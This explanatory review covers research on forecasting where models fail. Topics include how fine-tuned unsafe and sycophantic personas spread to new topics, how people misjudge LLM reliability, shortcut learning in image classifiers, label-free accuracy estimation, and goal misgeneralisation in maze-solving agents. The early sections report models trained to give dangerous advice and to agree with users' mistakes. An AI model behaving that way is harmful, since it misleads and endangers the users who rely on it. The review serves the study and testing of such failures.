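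AI models don't always predict the effects of fine-tuning well either. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked several models whether fine-tuning a model on a given dataset would increase a particular kind of misbehaviour. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.48 to 0.65, where guessing gives 0.5. A system that combined four signals reached 0.80. It relied almost entirely on how strongly the data encouraged misbehaviour of any kind, which fits the idea that models learn something more general than the topic of the examples. The test used multiple-choice questions, so the results may not reflect how models behave in open conversation.

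### Predicting how far a persona spreads

Mukherjee and colleagues predicted only how often a model will show a persona on a new topic, given how often it shows that persona on the topic it was trained on. They studied an unsafe persona, which gives dangerous advice, and a sycophantic one, which agrees with users' mistakes. They fine-tuned five models with different learning rates and other settings, so that some learned the persona strongly and others barely at all.

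For each pair of topics, they fitted a line:

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{new}}) = \alpha + \beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{trained}}).$$

Here $p$ is the share of answers that show the persona, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts each share into a position on a bell curve, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. With made-up values of $\alpha = -0.5$ and $\beta = 0.6$, the line gives these predictions:

| Unsafe answers on the training topic | Predicted unsafe answers on the new topic |
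|---|---|
| 16% | 14% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 84% | 54% |
| 98% | 77% |

When the researchers pooled all five models, a single line fitted the results well for each of the 14 topic pairs in their main comparison ($R^2$ of at least 0.9). Changing the learning rate or penalising large parameters mostly moved a model along the line. These changes therefore reduced unsafe answers on new topics mainly by making the model learn less on the training topic.

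Fitting existing results is easier than predicting new ones, so the researchers also fitted each line to four models and used it to predict the fifth. An $R^2$ of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the line did no better than the fifth model's average. The median $R^2$ was 0.94 for sycophancy and 0.67 for unsafe answers. The typical error was about 10 percentage points for both personas.

For unsafe answers, 7 of the 50 predictions had a negative $R^2$. The clearest failure was for OLMo-3-7B, trained on dangerous advice about extreme sports and tested on cooking, with an $R^2$ of −6.81. Its rate of unsafe cooking advice hardly varied, so even moderate errors would make $R^2$ very low, but the typical error was still 14.3 percentage points. When the new topic was medicine, the slope for OLMo-3 was 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. Unsafe behaviour spread less readily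 in OLMo-3, and the other models' results did not indicate that it would.

How far unsafe behaviour spread also depended on which layers the researchers trained. They trained only the first three layers of some models and only the last three of others, then compared models that gave unsafe answers about the training topic at similar rates. When that rate was at least 50%, models with trained last layers typically gave unsafe answers on other topics 28 percentage points less often. Sycophancy spread about equally whichever layers were trained. The difference between first and last layers also appeared in an ordinary reading-comprehension task, so it may be a general property of fine-tuning rather than something specific to personas.

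The method can be used only after training, because it requires the model's behaviour on the training topic, as well as other models' behaviour on both that topic and the new one. Someone must also choose the persona and the new topic in advance. A developer can use the method to estimate how much training on dangerous medical advice will affect a model's advice about home repairs, but could not have used it to discover that a model trained on bird names would behave as if it were living in the nineteenth century.

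## How well people predict where a model will fail

The researchers who tried to predict the side effects of fine-tuning could read the training data, but most people who use a language model have only seen it answer some questions, and must decide from those answers what else to trust it with. People judge one another in the same way. Someone who can solve university physics problems can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic, because people learn arithmetic first. A model may not acquire abilities in that order, so the same inference is less safe.

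*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a single success or failure doesn't show whether an ability is present. A child may fail a reasoning test because the wording confuses her, and a model may fail because of the prompt's format. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI system's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they weren't.

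### What people infer from one answer

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) measured how people use a model's answer to one question to judge whether it will answer another correctly. They call this the "human generalization function".

Survey participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using 16,347 questions from 79 tasks that ranged from law and mathematics to logic puzzles. People didn't change their estimate for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers used a program to find pairs more likely to change it.

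The researchers trained BERT on 18,480 of the judgements to estimate the function for pairs that nobody had judged. Given both questions and whether the model had answered the earlier one correctly, BERT predicted whether a person would change their estimate. It reached an AUC of 0.81 on 492 new pairs, compared with 0.60 for a rule that used only whether the earlier answer was correct and 0.5 for guessing. People's inferences therefore depend on the content of the questions, in a way that a program can partly learn.

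According to BERT's predictions, wrong answers affect people more than right ones, as they would if a person had given the answers. The average predicted probability that someone would change their estimate for another question was 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For instance, if a model failed an easy question about colour, people would probably change their estimate for a hard chemistry question, but a correct answer about colour would make little difference.

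Seeing a model answer one question correctly can badly mislead people about which others it can answer. Llama-2 70B, an open-weight model from 2023, correctly worked out which position a footballer was playing after several swaps. People who saw this became more confident that it could answer a nearly identical question about another team, but it got that question wrong. It also answered a question about Hume's moral philosophy correctly, then failed to identify which of two short scenarios described something clearly immoral.

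### When a better model leads to more wrong answers

An invented example shows why these beliefs matter. Model A answers 70% of questions correctly, but its users know its strengths and give it only the 60% of questions on which it scores 95%. Model B answers 85% correctly, and its users trust it with everything.

Out of 100 questions, model A's users give it 60, and it gets 57 right and 3 wrong. Model B's users give it all 100, and it gets 85 right and 15 wrong. B is the better model, but a question given to B is three times as likely to get a wrong answer as one given to A (15% against 5%).

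B still produces 28 more correct answers, so which arrangement is better depends on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a correct answer is worth 1 point and a question that users keep for themselves is worth 0:

| Points lost for each wrong answer | Total with model A | Total with model B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54 | 70 |
| 2 | 51 | 55 |
| 5 | 42 | 10 |
| 10 | 27 | −65 |

The totals are equal when a wrong answer loses 2⅓ points, and A's users do better when the penalty is larger. If B correctly answers every question that A does, B's users could match or beat A's total by giving B the same 60 questions, so they do worse only because they trust B with too many questions.

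Vafa and colleagues prove that, in principle, people could always choose questions in a way that makes a weaker model more accurate than a stronger one on the questions each receives. The proof applies to any two models that each get some questions right and some wrong, where the stronger one correctly answers every question the weaker one does.

To see how real models compare, the researchers combined the estimated human beliefs with the answers of eight language models. If $b$ is a person's estimated confidence that the model will be right, and $y$ is 1 when it is right and 0 when it is wrong, the score for one question is

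$$y\,b + \alpha(1-y)(1-b).$$

The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the wrong ones count. It corresponds to a user who hands over a question only when at least $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ sure of a correct answer, so $\alpha = 1$ means a threshold of 50% and $\alpha = 99$ a threshold of 99%. The researchers scaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. The table gives five of the eight models:

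| Threshold | Alpaca (7B) | Llama-2 (7B) | Llama-2 (70B) | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.466 | 0.494 | 0.512 | 0.528 | 0.569 |
| 90% | 0.397 | 0.396 | 0.393 | 0.397 | 0.408 |
| 95% | 0.393 | 0.390 | 0.384 | 0.386 | 0.386 |
| 99% | 0.392 | 0.388 | 0.381 | 0.382 | 0.379 |

GPT-4 scored highest at the 50% threshold and lowest at the 99% threshold. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence, so people may use these models where they fail.

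The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the ranking suggests. Scores at the 99% threshold span a range of just 0.013, come from 500 randomly sampled pairs of questions, and depend almost entirely on how much people doubted the wrong answers. Average confidence in those wrong answers works out at just over 60% for every model in the table. Because the scaling divides by each model's weighted number of right and wrong answers, GPT-4 gets almost no credit for making fewer mistakes. The result therefore shows that people were slightly worse at anticipating each of GPT-4's mistakes, but not that GPT-4 would make more of them in use. Nobody in the survey chose which questions to give a model, and each person saw only one earlier answer before revising an estimate.

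### Predicting what a model will choose

There doesn't seem to be a direct replication with models from 2025 or 2026. The closest later evidence concerns decisions with no correct answer, such as how much money to put into a risky investment. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) asked people to make a series of economic choices, then predict what GPT-4o would choose on behalf of a human user. Participants earned a bonus if a prediction was close to the model's average choice.

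In every problem, the average prediction of GPT-4o's choices was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Participants also tended to predict that the model would choose as they had. This tendency was about as strong when they predicted other people's choices, but those predictions were much more accurate because other people choose more like them. Participants with more experience of AI did not predict GPT-4o's choices better.

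He et al. use a number $r$ to describe the error in users' predictions. It is the share of the difference between the model's behaviour and people's behaviour that users anticipate. If people invest £50 on average, the model invests £80 and $r$ is one third, users will expect the model to invest £60.

Their theory implies that making a model's choices more like people's can leave users worse off. Suppose a user wants to invest £50, and the cost of any other amount is the square of the difference. Working out the decision herself would cost her the equivalent of 400. These numbers are invented, and $r$ is now one half:

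| Model | Actual difference from £50 | Difference she expects | Cost she expects | What she does | Her actual cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 50 | 25 | 625 | decides herself | 400 |
| Improved | 30 | 15 | 225 | uses the model | 900 |

The improvement makes the model look ready to use before it is. As with models A and B, the better model leads to a worse result because the user trusts it too much.

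GPT-4o is no longer current, and He and colleagues accept that newer models may behave more as people expect. They think people's tendency to predict that a model will choose what they would choose will last longer, because it doesn't depend on what the model does. People with different preferences will make different predictions about the same model, so some of those predictions will be wrong.

### Guessing the labels of strange images

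Some evidence suggests that people can anticipate a machine's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) tested whether 1,800 people could guess how a network would classify adversarial images, which many researchers at the time assumed nobody could do. In most of the experiments, they told participants that a machine had given a surprising answer and asked them to "think like a machine" and guess what it was.

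Many of the pictures were fooling images, meaningless patterns that a network confidently labels as a familiar object. For example, AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, labelled a golden blob a "bagel". Other pictures showed real objects or digits that someone had altered to change the network's answer.

Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, used the same data to calculate how often participants agreed with the machine on average.

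| Pictures | Task | People who beat chance | Average agreement | Agreement from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling patterns | Guess the machine's label from 48 | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Fooling patterns | Say what the picture is, from 48 labels | 90% | 10% | 2% |
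| Coloured static | Match a label to one of eight pictures | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits | Choose among the nine other digits | 89% | 16% | 11% |
| Photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label or a random one | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| Objects with an altered surface | Machine's label or a random one | 83% | 60% | 50% |

The share of people who beat chance shows whether the machine's labels have any connection with what people see, but it is a poor measure of how strong that connection is. With 48 labels, someone guessing at random would agree with the machine on one picture out of 48 on average, so agreeing on two was enough to count as beating chance. Zhou and Firestone also counted half of those who agreed on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that, by this method, about 45% of people guessing at random would count as beating chance. None of the 335 people in the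 two experiments with 48 labels agreed with the machine on half or more of the pictures.

People still did better than chance, and Dujmović and colleagues suspected that they were using superficial features such as colour to rule out unlikely labels. One fooling image contained a glowing orange curve, which the network labelled "volcano". If the other labels are random, "volcano" may be the only one that suggests something orange and glowing. To test this, the researchers instead offered competing labels, in this case "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". Across ten images with four labels each, participants agreed with the network 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were competing, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

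How often people agreed with the network also depended on the image. For each of ten categories, the researchers took the fooling images that people thought looked most and least like the category. When the alternative answers were random, people agreed with the network more often than chance on the most similar images and less often than chance on the least similar, although the network was equally confident about both. When the researchers generated new static images to fool two networks, agreement was at chance overall and not significantly above chance for any single image.

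When images that fooled nearly all of ten networks were shown with competing labels, two of the networks would agree more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person would agree only about 10% of the time. This is strong evidence that people and these networks classify the images differently, but the test was deliberately hard. The researchers picked alternative labels that matched visible features of the image, so people had good reason to choose them.

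Zhou and Firestone's experiments show that people can often recognise a connection between a picture and a label when they are given a short list of labels. Dujmović and colleagues show that people usually can't pick out the network's label when other labels fit the picture just as well. Neither set of experiments tests whether people can predict that a classifier will misclassify a given picture, which they would need to know before relying on it, because participants knew from the start that the pictures had surprising labels.

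Zhou and Firestone doubted that anyone could guess a network's label when the changes are tiny and cover the whole picture, as in a well-known picture of a panda that a network labels a gibbon. But they found signs that practice helps. In the experiment with static, people were more accurate in later trials, although they saw only eight pictures.

### Uneven capability

Researchers often call a model's capability "jagged" when the model does well on some tasks and badly on others that look equally easy. A 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues made the idea widely known. According to He and colleagues, management consultants in the experiment could do worse with GPT-4 than without it on tasks it handled badly. The consultants had little warning because GPT-4 did well on other tasks that seemed similar.

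Models have improved greatly since then, but their abilities are still uneven, as the errors in counting the legs of altered animals show. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) asked GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro for a web app to practise three chess endgames in which White can win in one move. The models could write hundreds of lines of working code for a board with movable pieces, but most often they filled it with impossible positions, such as one where Black was already in check on White's turn. A novice programmer might struggle to make the pieces move but would at least check that the app had usable puzzles.

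Mineault and colleagues think such gaps arise because training data record what people produce but seldom how they monitor and correct their own work. The chess app is an informal test that newer models may pass, and it doesn't show that missing data caused the failure. But it illustrates how users can wrongly expect a model that can write an app to check it too, because people with that skill normally have that habit.

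### Learning where a model is reliable

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, treats uneven performance as an information problem. A user may know how good a model is on average but not whether it will get the task at hand right.

His model places tasks along a line. The AI knows the correct answers at certain points, scattered at random, and estimates the answers in between. For a task at distance $d$ from one end of a gap of length $X$, the expected squared error is

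$$\frac{d(X-d)}{X}.$$

The error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a gap, where it reaches $X/4$. Long gaps are therefore worse than short ones, and they also contain more tasks. Gans compares this to a bridge with equal numbers of 2-metre and 8-metre spans. The average span is 5 metres. But someone crossing the bridge spends 20% of the distance on short spans and 80% on long ones, so the average span under their feet is

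$$0.2 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 8 = 6.8 \text{ metres}.$$

A person who considers any span over 6 metres unsafe should refuse to cross, even though the average span seems acceptable. When the known points fall at random, the gap around a typical task is twice as long as the average gap, so a test that weights every gap equally will underestimate the errors that users meet.

Gans compares a "blind" user, who must rely on the model for every task or none, with a "calibrated" one, who can see how reliable it is on each task. The benefit to each depends on $R$, the error a user can tolerate divided by the average error. On a scale where a perfect answer is worth 1 and not using the model is worth 0, his formulas give these values:

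| $R$ | Blind user | Calibrated user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

Knowing where a model works is most valuable when its average error is close to or somewhat above what the user can tolerate, and adds almost nothing when the model is very reliable. Real users know this only partly, because they have to learn it from experience. Gans shows that this learning can be slow even for sophisticated users if tasks differ in many ways or reliability changes sharply from one task to the next.

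Gans also uses the model to explain why surprising failures could persist as AI improves. The model assumes that new knowledge shrinks every gap by the same proportion. Doubling the number of supports would therefore shorten the bridge's spans to 1 and 4 metres, but a person would still spend 80% of the crossing on the longer ones. Developers could make the gaps more even by training an AI system specifically on its failures, which Gans treats as a separate kind of improvement.

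Gans assumes that users know the model's average error, so in his analysis a better model never leaves them worse off. The harm in the earlier examples occurs only when users misjudge the model, and the experiments with GPT-4o suggest that many people do. However, his analysis is purely theoretical and assumes that errors come only from gaps in the AI's knowledge.

### Partly learned intermediate steps

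A model can also fail on particular inputs because it has only partly learned a step the task depends on. Tsiokos demonstrated this in *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (October 2026), using an artificial game in which every correct answer is known.

In each round, a network is given a board on which four weights lie in five slots. The total weight in the first slot makes the board low (12 or less), middle (13 to 23) or high (24 or more). A high board turns a hidden switch on, a low board turns it off, and a middle board leaves it unchanged. The switch affects how likely the next board is to be low, middle or high, and the network must predict these probabilities. To do this well, it needs at least a rough estimate of the first slot's total, but training scores only its predictions.

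On average, the networks' error was at least 45 times smaller than that of a predictor that knew the current board exactly but ignored earlier ones. But on specially constructed sequences of boards, the networks' worst predictions put about 25% of the probability in the wrong place, compared with 19% for the predictor without a memory. A network would make a 25% error if it had the switch the wrong way round.

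Tsiokos also checked what the networks had learned about the totals. A simple classifier could read the first slot's total from a network's internal activity on 97–98% of boards. For the other four slots, which don't affect the answer, the classifier's accuracy fell from about 30% to 5–10% during training. The networks didn't learn even the first slot's total perfectly. Three later networks, which also trained on long sequences, misclassified 473 boards, and 433 of these had totals within 1 of a cutoff. Fewer than 4% of all possible boards are that close.

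Someone who knew that the network was adding up weights could have guessed that it would fail near the cutoffs, but its average score alone gave no reason to expect this.

Further experiments tested whether the intermediate step caused the errors. Tsiokos trained networks to output the totals as well as the predictions, then fed those totals into the prediction. Each network then put 39–117 boards in the wrong category, compared with 331–725 before. When the exact totals were supplied instead, there were 2 or fewer errors if each possible total had its own input, and 10–317 if the totals were entered as ordinary numbers.

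A network can also lose a step it has already learned. Tsiokos took networks that correctly added up all 1,555 test sequences and continued training them only on prediction. After one update with a standard optimiser, the networks still got between 5 and 518 of the sequences right.

The compared networks were trained on the same data, so gaps in the data can't explain these differences. But partly learned totals don't explain every failure. Of 42 faulty predictions that Tsiokos examined in detail, 20 coincided with a misread board, 3 came from how the network carried information between rounds, and 19 remain unexplained. The networks had only about 40,000 parameters, and nobody has yet tested whether large language models fail for the same reason.

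## Testing and forecasting behaviour on unusual inputs

Tsiokos was able to expose his networks' worst errors with specially constructed sequences of boards because he knew every correct answer and which step to examine. Researchers have developed more general ways to find or forecast errors that don't show up in an average score, but most work only if someone already suspects a feature or has examples of the unusual inputs.

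### Networks that differ only by chance

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. The cow and camel pictures are an extreme case of underspecification.

Chance can affect which rule a network learns. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers used in training. The standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on ordinary test pictures and 2.4 points on pixelated versions. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 networks would typically differ by about half a point on ordinary pictures and 11 points on pixelated ones.

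Networks that detect diabetic eye disease had the same problem when the researchers tested them on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data. A developer who retrains a network therefore can't assume that an earlier stress test still applies, even if the code, data and ordinary test score are the same.

### Average and worst-group accuracy

Suppose the background matches the animal in 95% of test pictures. A network that is 98% accurate on those pictures and 60% accurate on the rest has an average accuracy of

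$$0.95 \times 98\% + 0.05 \times 60\% = 96.1\%.$$

A second network that is 96% accurate on both kinds of picture has an average of 96.0%. A developer who compares averages will choose the first network, although it gets four in ten mismatched pictures wrong.

Worst-group accuracy shows the difference. The tester divides the test set into groups, usually one for each combination of label and spurious feature, and reports the lowest group accuracy. This is 60% for the first network and 96% for the second.

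*An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks* (Le, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2025) measured both figures for five networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on Waterbirds and on ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs. In the ISIC training set, nearly half the benign lesions had a coloured patch beside them and none of the malignant ones did. For the test, the researchers added patches to photographs of malignant lesions.

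| Network | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Skin lesions, average | Skin lesions, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83% | 46% | 84% | 37% |
| ResNet-50 | 88% | 63% | 83% | 22% |
| ResNeXt | 89% | 70% | 86% | 42% |
| ViT-B/16 | 87% | 65% | 83% | 16% |
| DeiT | 88% | 66% | 83% | 12% |

On the skin images, the averages are within 3 points of one another, while worst-group accuracy varies by 30 points. The averages would be even higher in an ordinary test. Half the birds in this Waterbirds test were on mismatched backgrounds, compared with 5% in training. With the training mixture, ResNet-18's results imply an average of about 96%, close to that of the made-up network above.

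Worst-group accuracy can't reveal a weakness in a group that nobody has labelled. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this hidden stratification, a term from work on medical images by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues. A network can detect most cancers but consistently miss a rare, aggressive type, and testers will not notice if their data is labelled only "cancer" or "no cancer".

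Testing on very small groups can also make a model look better than it is. In most of the datasets in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, the groups that broke the spurious correlation had only two examples each. When the researchers used these examples to choose between versions of a corrected model, the scores greatly overestimated how well the chosen model would do on the test set. A model that is right on 60% of such cases has a 36% chance of getting both examples right. If ten such models make independent errors, there is about a 99% chance that at least one gets both right.

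### What a test without failures shows

If a model fails on a fraction $p$ of inputs, the chance that it passes 300 independent tests is $(1-p)^{300}$. At a failure rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%, as long as future inputs come from the same source as the tests.

The bound is much weaker for unusual inputs. If 5% of the animal pictures have mismatched backgrounds, 300 tests will include only about 15 of them. A model that passes all 15 could still have a failure rate of up to 18% on such pictures. If half the pictures in actual use had mismatched backgrounds, the overall failure rate could be about 9%. A test with no mismatched pictures would set no limit on how often the model fails on them.

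### Pairs of inputs that differ in one feature

D'Amour and colleagues use the term contrastive evaluations for tests that change only one feature of an input, as with the edited horse pictures and the rewritten chatbot responses.

Le and colleagues did this with Waterbirds by pasting the same test birds onto both water and land. They also trained ResNet-18 on several versions of the dataset, with different shares of mismatched backgrounds but the same number of pictures:

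| Training pictures with a mismatched background | Accuracy, waterbirds on water | Accuracy, the same birds on land |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 83% | 84% |
| 25% | 90% | 74% |
| 5% | 91% | 46% |
| 0% | 94% | 22% |

In the third row, accuracy differs by 45 points. The birds are the same, so the network must have changed its answer for at least 45% of them when only the background changed. The first row rules out the possibility that waterbirds are simply harder to recognise on land. The last row shows that even a network trained without any exceptions didn't rely entirely on the background, since it recognised about a fifth of the waterbirds on land.

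A paired test covers only the features that the tester thinks of, and it can mislead if the edit also changes something else, such as the sharpness of an object's outline. The tests that suppress shape or texture can mislead in the same way.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The tests described so far require correct labels for the unusual inputs, which can be expensive to collect. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for estimating accuracy on new data without these labels. The method uses agreement, the share of inputs on which two networks give the same answer, right or wrong.

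Earlier researchers had found that accuracy on familiar data often predicts accuracy on new data. When they plotted many models, the points fell close to a line

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{new}}) = a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy}_{\text{familiar}}) + b,$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the same bell-curve conversion as in the predictions of how far a persona spreads. Finding $a$ and $b$ this way requires labels for the new data. Baek and colleagues found that agreement between pairs of neural networks often follows nearly the same line, so they could estimate $a$ and $b$ from agreement instead:

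1. Measure each network's accuracy on familiar, labelled data.
2. Measure how often each pair of networks agrees on the familiar data and on the new data.
3. Fit a line to the agreement figures to find $a$ and $b$.
4. Use that line to convert each network's familiar accuracy into an estimate for the new data.

CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are two newer collections of pictures that researchers gathered to resemble CIFAR-10. For a network with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, the published lines give these results:

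| New collection | Estimate from the agreement line | Accuracy according to the true accuracy line |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 88.6% | 87.9% |
| CIFAR-10.2 | 87.6% | 83.6% |

These differences are close to the average errors that Baek and colleagues measured with a refined version of the method, which were 1.1 points for CIFAR-10.1 and 3.9 for CIFAR-10.2. The method doesn't require a large collection of separately trained networks. With saved copies from different points in a single training run, the average error on CIFAR-10.1 was 2.2 points.

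The method did worse on two collections where the points did not fall close to a line, with average errors of 5.5 percentage points for images of cancer tissue and 5.0 for camera-trap photographs. A developer can get some warning of such failures by checking how well the line fits the agreement figures, which requires no labels. But a good fit doesn't guarantee a good estimate. For CIFAR-10.2, the agreement line fitted almost perfectly ($R^2 = 0.996$), but the estimates were still about 4 percentage points out because the accuracy line had a different slope.

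Nobody has fully explained why the two lines match. In the experiments, they matched for neural networks but not for other kinds of classifier. Agreement can also be misleading. If every network in a group has learned to identify animals by the ground they stand on, they will all label a cow on sand "camel", with 100% agreement and zero accuracy.

*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), the largest comparison of such methods, supports this concern. It tested ten ways of predicting performance without labels, including agreement, on 29 datasets and 1,444 trained models. Most methods did well when the new images were artificially corrupted versions of familiar ones, which is how earlier papers had usually tested them. They generally failed on natural changes and did poorly where a spurious correlation was strong.

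### Predicting which answers are wrong

An error predictor estimates whether a model's answer to a particular input is right. Developers can build one by collecting the model's answers, marking each as right or wrong, and training a second model to predict the mark. A simpler predictor uses only the first model's confidence.

Average thresholded confidence, one of the ten methods in *ODP-Bench*, estimates a network's accuracy on new data from its confidence in its answers. If the network is 90% accurate on familiar data, the tester sets a confidence threshold that 90% of its answers on that data exceed. If 70% of its answers on new data exceed the same threshold, its estimated accuracy there is 70%.

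In Baek and colleagues' comparison, this estimate was off by an average of 1.2 points on CIFAR-10.1, 11.9 on the cancer tissue images and 12.1 on the camera-trap photographs. The method was also generally inaccurate for networks that did badly on the new data, which are the ones a developer most needs to identify.

Shortcuts can make a network confident and wrong. A network that identifies animals by the ground they stand on may call a cow on sand a camel, as confidently as it labels a real camel there, so a confidence threshold can't separate the two answers. A second model, trained on the network's answers marked right or wrong, can use more information than confidence alone, but it needs examples of the mistakes it is supposed to predict. If none of the marked pictures shows a cow on sand, it has no data from which to predict an error there. It could also learn a shortcut, such as treating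 every dark picture as a likely mistake.

### What saliency maps miss

Saliency maps, such as the heatmaps that exposed the copyright tag on the horse pictures, can reveal a spurious feature nobody suspected. But people can miss what the maps show, as they did at first with the padding around the aeroplanes.

Even when people know what to look for, a heatmap may show only part of the problem. Le and colleagues used Grad-CAM to make a heatmap for each unit in the last hidden layer of ResNet-18, then measured how much of each unit's highlighted area fell on the coloured patch in the skin photographs. Some units consistently highlighted the patch, with more than 70% of their highlighted area falling on it. Other units highlighted the patch in some photographs and the lesion in others.

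The researchers disconnected the units with scores above 70%. Accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch rose only from 37% to 40%, whereas it should have risen sharply if those units had caused most of the network's reliance on the patch. Much of the information about the patch must therefore have reached the output through units whose heatmaps did not specifically highlight it.

This test was also easier than searching for an unknown feature, because the researchers had outlines of the patches to compare with the heatmaps. A heatmap shows which part of an image a network uses, but not which property of that part. If it highlights a bird, the network could equally be using the bird's shape, its colour or a faint pattern in its feathers.

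Features spread over the whole image are especially hard to find with saliency maps, as researchers discovered when they tried to locate the cue that models use to predict race from X-rays. These cases are good evidence that saliency maps can miss spurious features, but they don't show how often this happens.

### Forecasting which goal an agent learns

An agent trained by reinforcement learning acts to earn a reward, and several goals can fit the same rewards. If an agent always gets its reward for reaching a red cross, it could learn to seek red things, crosses, or any object.

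Goal misgeneralisation happens when an agent still acts competently in new conditions but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. For example, it might find its way efficiently to the wrong object. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict which goal an agent would pursue from a description of its training.

Researchers trained small convolutional networks to move through randomly generated mazes of 8 by 8 squares. The networks received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object and a penalty of 0.1 for every step that didn't reach it. Some networks trained on only one goal object, such as a red cross, and others then trained on a second. Some mazes also contained a distractor that earned no reward.

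The researchers then put each of 298 agents in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, with 100 attempts at each. The objects included one colour and two shapes that no agent had been rewarded for reaching.

The agents' choices were consistent. Brown and Young scored how strongly each agent preferred each object, using the Elo system that ranks chess players. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs predicted the preferred object in 89.7% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Shape usually influenced the choice more than colour. Crosses were the most salient feature. Black was the least salient, perhaps because the maze walls were also black.

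#### How the forecast works

The forecasting method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, $w$. The value of an object is

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where $\phi$ lists the object's features, with a 1 for each feature it has and a 0 for the rest. The matrix $S$ represents salience. It sets how quickly the agent comes to value each feature, and how learning to value one feature changes the value of another. When there is one object in the maze, the predicted probability that the agent goes to it is $e^v/(1+e^v)$.

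To make a forecast, the researchers simulate training stage by stage, adjusting $w$ to increase the value of the rewarded object. Without a distractor, the adjustments stop when the value reaches a fixed ceiling. The entries of $S$, the ceiling and the starting value total 57 numbers. The researchers fitted these numbers to the choices of many agents at once and use the same ones for every agent.

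The published matrix can be used to calculate how much of a goal's value comes from each of its features. The figures below assume that every feature starts with a value of zero:

| Training | Share of value from colour | Share of value from shape |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 33% | 67% |
| Red diamond | 56% | 44% |
| Black cross | 13% | 87% |
| Red plus sign, then red cross | 66% | 34% |

The first two rows match what the agents did. The agent trained on red crosses preferred crosses to red things, and the agent trained on red diamonds preferred red things to diamonds. This match is only a check on the calculation, because the researchers used those agents to fit the matrix.

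#### The link to conditioning

Brown and Young took some of their inspiration from the Rescorla–Wagner model of 1972, which describes how animals learn that a signal predicts food or a shock. In its standard form, the change in the strength of signal $i$ on each trial is

$$\Delta V_i = \alpha_i \beta \left(\lambda - \sum_j V_j\right),$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the salience of the signal, $\beta$ is a learning rate, and $\lambda$ is the most that the outcome can support. The sum covers all the signals present, so they share a limited total.

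This sharing has two consequences. In overshadowing, an animal that sees a bright light and hears a faint tone before every meal learns mostly about the light. In blocking, an animal that has already learned that the light predicts food learns little about a tone that is later presented with it, because the light already fully predicts the food.

The maze agents showed something similar. In the table, the cross receives 67% of the value when it is part of the first goal, but only 34% when the agent has already learned to value red. When two successive goals shared a feature, the trained agents likewise valued that feature more and the new one less than they would have otherwise. The effect also resembles gradient starvation.

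#### How accurate the forecasts are

Brown and Young measured the difference between predicted and observed choices with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for a perfect prediction. On types of training left out of the fitting, the method's divergence was 0.153, compared with 0.368 for assigning equal probability to every outcome. Fitting a separate score for every object and every agent, which requires seeing the agents' choices first, gave a divergence of 0.092. The method therefore achieved about 78% of the improvement over equal probabilities that scores of this kind could provide.

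The method also predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of cases, or 79.0% when the researchers ignored attempts that reached neither object. Both figures come from the data used for fitting, so they are weaker evidence that the method can forecast behaviour.

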